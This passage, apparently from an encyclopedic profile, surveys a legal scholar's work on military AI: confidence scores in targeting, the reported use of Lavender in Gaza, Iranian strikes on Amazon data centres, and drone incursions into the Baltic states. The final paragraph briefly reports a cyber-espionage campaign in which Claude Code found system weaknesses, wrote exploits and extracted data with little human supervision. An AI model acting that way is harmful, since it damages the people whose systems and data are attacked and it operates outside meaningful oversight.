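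Klonowska and van der Maarel object to the name "sensing" because it makes the projects sound like mere improvements in observation, which could lead lawyers to leave them out of debates about military AI. They also worry about growing dependence on AI and on the companies that supply it, and point out that somebody always chooses whom to watch. They base their argument on Army statements and marketing material, and may overestimate how much the label conceals. The Army wrote in its 2023 definition that deep sensing "supports targeting", which should be enough to alert a lawyer. On Klonowska's reading of Article 36, a station that proposes targets would probably need a legal review whatever the Army called it.

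### Confidence scores and doubt

A dashboard can also show a confidence score, a number that a model attaches to an output to indicate how likely it is to be correct, such as 0.9 beside a box marked "military truck". Designers hope that soldiers will trust outputs with high scores and check those with low ones. Klonowska found that armed forces struggle to interpret the scores and that users often find them frustrating.

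Frustrated soldiers may stop using a system, so armed forces have experimented with setting a threshold beforehand. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the software could hide every detection that scores lower. This simplifies the soldier's screen, but it means somebody else has decided how much uncertainty is acceptable. The right threshold also depends on the object. An officer may be glad not to see every uncertain detection of a truck, but would want to know about a possible school bus beside the target.

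Klonowska told the Asser Institute that states are funding "trust calibration" projects to get decision-makers to adopt these systems and reject them less often. Calibrating trust should mean matching it to a system's reliability, which would lead to more rejections if the system is unreliable.

An example with invented numbers shows why a score can be misleading even after an honest test. Suppose developers test a model on 1,000 vehicles to which it gives a score of 0.9 for "military truck". It is correct for 900 of them, so the score looks accurate. But 900 of the vehicles were photographed in dry weather and only 100 in rain. The model is correct for 840 of the vehicles in dry weather, or 93 per cent, but only 60 of those in rain, or 60 per cent. During a rainy week, an officer sees 50 vehicles on the screen with the same score of 0.9. Based on the overall test result, the officer would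 expect about five mistakes, but there would be about 20.

Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. If there is doubt about whether a house or school is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. The Protocol doesn't give a percentage, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers these presumptions.

Klonowska warns that a confidence score does not translate directly into this kind of doubt. The score is an estimate based on patterns in the training data, while the commander has to decide about one vehicle and may have other information, such as a report that aid workers have borrowed an army truck. Even if the software is right that the vehicle is a military truck, the commander could still have serious doubts about attacking it. Scores can still be useful. If the officer in the illustration knew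 the figure for rain, it would be a good reason to wait or look for a second source. But without such knowledge of the system and its surroundings, Klonowska argues, a court can learn little from the number about how certain the commander was or whether the attack was lawful.

### Reasonable reliance

Because nobody can check every AI output, Klonowska proposes a standard of reasonable reliance. Under it, commanders should actively question whether relying on an AI system is reasonable in the situation at hand. She regards managing the system's uncertainties as part of their job.

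She identifies several obstacles to careful thought, the most obvious of which is speed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the same concern at a hearing in Washington in September. The Carnegie Endowment describes scores and target lists that arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them, and calls the result "manufactured clarity". Faster operations can also mean fewer "legal breaks", pauses long enough for somebody to consider the law.

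Explanations of a model's output are of limited help. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model. If it highlights the back of a truck, the officer learns that this part of the image influenced the model, but not whether it was good evidence. Officers who trust the system too little ignore useful warnings, and those who trust it too much stop checking its output.

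Klonowska also sees legal disincentives to rejecting the software's recommendations. In a hypothetical case, an officer who hits the wrong building can call it an honest mistake if they followed the software, but has to explain their decision if they overruled it. Reasonable reliance would correct some of this imbalance, because the officer would have to explain following the software as well.

The thesis focuses particularly on dynamic targeting, in which forces attack targets they did not plan for. A commander may have only minutes to decide, which is too little time to investigate how a model works, so much of the questioning would have to happen earlier. In the illustration, staff who knew that the model had trouble with rain could forbid, before the operation, any attack on a truck in wet weather based on the software alone, and the commander would then only need to check the weather.

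For that, the armed force has to test the system in different conditions and give commanders the results. Klonowska's standard is hard for commanders to meet if their own institutions don't do this, and she says updated systems usually aren't adequately tested. Even a good figure for the system's performance in rain would apply only to the version the engineers tested, so the staff would need a new one after the next update.

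## Her analysis of events in Gaza, the Gulf and the Baltic states

Klonowska has also applied the law to reported events in current wars. Whether an attack was lawful often depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. Armed forces seldom disclose this, so the conclusions in these analyses tend to be firmer about the rules than about the events.

### Gaza

In November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had allegedly used Gospel and Lavender to find targets in Gaza. One interviewee told the magazine that early in the war officers spent as little as 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. Klonowska reviewed experts' responses in a post for Articles of War's *Israel-Hamas 2024 Symposium* (2024). At the time, the IDF had not disclosed how long its legal review of a target took.

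The IDF has publicised its AI programmes. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, it says that targets selected by AI go through processes meant to ensure meaningful human involvement before an attack. Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* quotes an anonymous source who told the Guardian that somebody looks over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Both accounts could be true, since they differ only on how thoroughly a person checks the targets. A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, cites two people familiar with the operation who said that AI refilled the list of targets fast enough for the campaign to continue without a break. It also describes a fierce debate among senior officers about the quality of intelligence gathered by AI.

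Much of the disagreement in Klonowska's survey is about those 20 seconds. Tal Mimran, an Israeli law lecturer who has served in the IDF, and his co-author Dahan argue that the software is only the first step, because operational, legal and intelligence authorities examine each target separately afterwards. If so, the 20 seconds could be the final approval of a file that several people had already checked. Bo and Dorsey reply that, with or without AI, nobody can carry out the duty of precautions without time to look closely at a target. Elliott finds it implausible that officers could make dispassionate legal decisions so quickly amid national trauma and fury.

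The experts also disagree about whether officers can resist the software's recommendations. Bo warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Mimran and colleagues answer that IDF commanders can always disregard a recommendation, though Mimran has conceded elsewhere that commanders under pressure are more likely to accept one.

Klonowska sorts the responses by their starting point. Some experts ask whether people met their legal duties, whatever tools they used. Others ask whether the AI itself made those duties harder to meet, for example because its speed encourages more attacks or because one algorithm's error skews the next one's output. She wants more work of the second kind, based on evidence from real battlefields. The distinction is useful, although some experts make both kinds of argument, including Bo and Dorsey, who also discuss errors specific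 to AI.

She adds that nearly everyone had overlooked the engineers. Somebody had to decide whose data to label "Hamas operative" when training Lavender, and whether 90 per cent accuracy in a test was good enough. She also warns against romanticising people or machines, since flawed people build the machines meant to correct human flaws.

Her conclusion is less careful than her survey. She writes that the experts find that fast, unexplained recommendations undermine precautions and are likely to worsen civilian harm, but Mimran and Dahan do not accept that such recommendations undermine precautions under the IDF's procedures. She doesn't say whether any particular strike was lawful. The public facts would not have supported such a judgment, which would have required the file on the target, including who checked it and what they knew.

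She and Kwik later drew on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine for a research agenda, *Artificial intelligence in contemporary conflicts and the future of military law* (2026), which she had earlier titled "Future Frontlines". They recommend research on private companies, human-machine interaction, patterns of targeting, how enemies adapt, and how systems are reviewed and verified.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

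On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike in Bahrain damaged a third, possibly by landing nearby. Banking and food-delivery apps stopped working for many people in the Emirates. Within two weeks, Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, who co-directs the manual she manages, published a legal analysis in Just Security, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

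They first ask whether the buildings were military objectives. Iran, like Israel and the United States, has not joined Additional Protocol I, but customary law contains the same two-part test. A building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon does not satisfy the first part, because the particular data centre has to serve the armed forces or be certain to do so in future. A centre that processes military intelligence or runs military AI would qualify, but one that only stores personnel records for park rangers would not. Nor would a centre where a company once trained a military model, if the centre no longer supports that model.

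Klonowska and Schmitt say the second part matters more, since the threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low. But they also write that any reliance by US or other forces on the Gulf centres for operations in the region would clearly satisfy the second part, so it would exclude little. Backups make the second part harder to apply, because if the military's data is also in two other centres, destroying one may barely slow its operations. Klonowska and Schmitt still regard the advantage as definite but smaller, and consider its size later, under proportionality. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also treats backups as irrelevant to whether an advantage exists. A critic could answer that an advantage close to zero is not "definite" in any ordinary sense. In this case, backups may have offered less protection than usual, since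 the strikes impaired two of Amazon's three cloud zones in the Emirates at once, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026).

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Taken literally, this would make the strikes unlawful, because an attacker must establish what a building is before bombing it. Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran believed its enemies might be using the centres. On the prevailing view, the presumption of civilian status applies here too. How much doubt about a target an attacker may accept then depends on the target's value, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong.

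Klonowska and Schmitt found no public report that any of the armed forces involved used these centres to store secret files or for AI processing. They doubt that secret US files were in the Gulf, because American rules require cloud companies to keep government data in the United States or on military premises unless an official authorises otherwise. They consider AI processing more plausible, because forces that need results quickly want computers close to the fighting.

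They then assume, for the sake of argument, that the centres did serve armed forces. Suppose a building holds 1,000 servers, 50 of which run military software. The entire building is a lawful target, but lawyers disagree about how to treat the other 950 servers. The United States and Israel view them as part of a single military objective, so their destruction does not count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross favours the view that the attacker must weigh the loss of any servers it can identify as purely civilian and must consider less harmful means, such as a cyber operation against the 50. The difference may be smaller in practice, since cloud companies rarely reveal whose data is stored where.

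On both views, the attacker must also consider foreseeable indirect harm, such as patients dying because a hospital's systems fail. Being unable to check a bank balance does not count as such harm unless it eventually leads to something like severe hunger.

Klonowska and Schmitt leave aside whether civilian data is itself an "object" that the law protects. Experts discussed this question at a November 2025 workshop on AI and cyber operations, which Klonowska describes in *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (Articles of War, 2026). Some would protect only "essential" data. She calls this impractical, partly because it is hard to say when data stops being essential.

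A defending state must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under its control from attacks, and Klonowska and Schmitt suggest how this could apply to the cloud. A state can avoid shared data centres, as South Korea did by building a separate one for defence. When North Korea attacked that centre in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. A state that needs commercial technology can put its servers in separate modules, which Amazon already makes for the Pentagon. If that is impossible, it can keep military work out of centres that support hospitals or banks. Separate buildings offer the clearest protection because, according to *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 Just Security primer, only the structures in military use on a larger site can be targets.

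Companies may find this difficult. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), by four lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, states that many technology companies cannot currently separate military work from civilian services. When a government buys an ordinary commercial product, the only difference between the two may be who is using it.

Klonowska and Schmitt reach no final verdict because they lack the facts needed at each step. The strikes were unlawful if the centres had no present or planned military use. If the centres did have such a use, the verdict would still depend on how much Iran's enemies relied on them, what Iran knew, and what civilian harm it could foresee. More than a month later, UNIDIR found no public information on whether the centres were contributing to military operations.

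Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are much more willing to condemn Iran. They call the strikes "likely war crimes" because nothing indicated that the centres served military AI or would do so. They also argue that attacking even a centre with military users could be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, because a drone cannot hit only the military servers. Klonowska and Schmitt would treat the building as one lawful target and consider the civilian servers, if at all, under the rules on proportionality and precautions.

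On the evidence, Klonowska and Schmitt's caution is easier to defend. The absence of public proof that the centres had a military use doesn't show what Iran's commanders knew, and a war crime requires proof of intent. Moffet and Travers are themselves more cautious about the reported American and Israeli bombing of data centres in Tehran on 5 March, saying there is too little information to decide whether it was a war crime. Their demand that states physically separate military and civilian centres doesn't depend on who was right about the strikes. They compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. Klonowska and Schmitt also recommend separation, but only as far as it is feasible.

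### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

In March 2026, Ukrainian drones crashed in Lithuania and Latvia, and one hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. On 7 May, three drones flew from Russia into Latvia. One exploded at an oil storage site and damaged empty tanks, another crashed in a field, and the third flew out again. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted these three from targets in Russia. In *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, published in Just Security that year, Klonowska and Schmitt consider what follows if the diversion was deliberate and what follows if it was accidental.

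Either explanation is technically possible. Russia could have used spoofing, which feeds a drone false satellite signals and can sometimes steer it to a chosen place. It could also have used jamming, which only blocks the signals. A jammed drone with AI on board might continue its attack on its own and mistake a Latvian oil terminal for the Russian one it was meant to hit.

A state breaches another state's sovereignty if it causes aircraft to enter that state's airspace without consent, whether or not it meant to. Schmitt and Klonowska therefore call Russia's breach "irrefutable", even if the drone's software chose the wrong terminal and nobody could have foreseen that. Russian interference need only have been a significant cause of the incursion. Russia also cannot plead an event beyond its control, because its interference helped cause the event.

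This reasoning also seems to apply to Ukraine, although they do not pursue the point. Ukraine launched the drones and supplied the software that may have misidentified a target. It would have a better excuse than Russia because an enemy interfered with its drones' navigation, but by May the earlier crashes had warned both sides.

Intent does matter under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the use of force. The explosion at the oil site and the damage to the chimney were serious enough to count as force. But the Charter prohibits force "against" another state, and Schmitt and Klonowska take that word to imply a purpose. States have generally not treated stray missiles as uses of force against the country where they land. If Russia was only defending itself against Ukrainian drones and one went astray, it arguably didn't use force against Latvia.

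They argue that this excuse may not hold if the diversion was foreseeable. If Russia knew, or should have known, that its interference would probably send armed drones into neighbouring countries, and it took no precautions and gave no warning, its disregard could count as purpose. The March crashes make it hard for Russia to claim ignorance in May. On similar grounds, they find that Russia violated the law of neutrality even if the diversion was accidental, though they call it a close case.

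They find the drones that caused no damage harder to classify. They lean towards calling these incursions uses of force because the drones were armed. They cite in support a minority of the Tallinn Manual's experts, who thought that an unauthorised military aircraft affecting a state's national security could amount to an armed attack, the graver category that permits self-defence. But they conclude that even the incidents that caused damage fell short of an armed attack. These positions are compatible, but the minority's opinion is weak support for their view because they reject its main conclusion.

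International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) favours a different approach to AI in cyber operations, judging conduct by effects, causation and foreseeability because evidence of anyone's intention may not exist. Applying this approach to the Baltic incidents would make it easier to hold Russia responsible for using force. It would also risk treating an accident as an attack during a war on NATO's border, which is a good reason to keep some requirement of purpose. Schmitt and Klonowska's test of conscious disregard is a reasonable compromise, but it still requires evidence of what Russian operators knew about the drones they were jamming.

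### What companies owe

In her March 2026 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Klonowska pointed out that international humanitarian law applies to states, not companies. A company that sells targeting software has no direct duty under that law to consider distinction or proportionality, but its design choices affect whether the officers who use the software can comply.

Her example was the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of Anthropic's Claude model in targeting. Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. The government classified the company as a "supply chain risk", but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the armed forces would keep using Claude for up to six months. According to Klonowska, the dispute shows how much companies influence military practice through design. She also said it revealed that AI companies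 did not know clearly how the military would use their systems or what limits the government was imposing.

The second point is better supported than the first. By March, Anthropic's refusal had not stopped the military from using the model, and Moffet and Travers thought the refusal had little effect. Microsoft is a better example of a company's power. In autumn 2025 it cut off an Israeli intelligence unit's access to cloud services that the unit had reportedly used to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. In both cases the company was deciding which military uses to permit, although humanitarian law gives that responsibility to states. Klonowska said states had not been very clear about how they would ensure that the technology they use complies with the law.

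Individual employees face a more immediate risk. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the experts at the November workshop disagreed about how this applies to engineers who work alongside troops. If an engineer retrains a targeting model on Monday and stays on call until Friday, some experts would allow the enemy to attack the engineer only during Monday's work, while others would allow it all week. The second view makes a service contract dangerous and could discourage companies from sending the people commanders need to ask whether a model is still working properly.

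States can also work through hackers and other groups outside their armed forces. The Lieber Institute lists a post by Klonowska on AI and the attribution of such groups' conduct to states, part of a series on Maddocks's *Attribution of Non-State Actor Conduct During Armed Conflict* (2026). Maddocks argues that the prevailing interpretation of the attribution rules lets states do through proxies what they could not lawfully do themselves.

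Klonowska also said in the March interview that military AI systems "are not advanced; the aspirations are". She was describing military systems at that date, not AI in general. Two months earlier, in her post on the workshop, she had described a cyber-espionage campaign in which Claude Code found weaknesses in its targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them and extracted data with little human supervision. More capable models do not remove the problem she criticised in the interview, which was that armed forces use many AI applications before testing them properly and for tasks nobody designed them to do.
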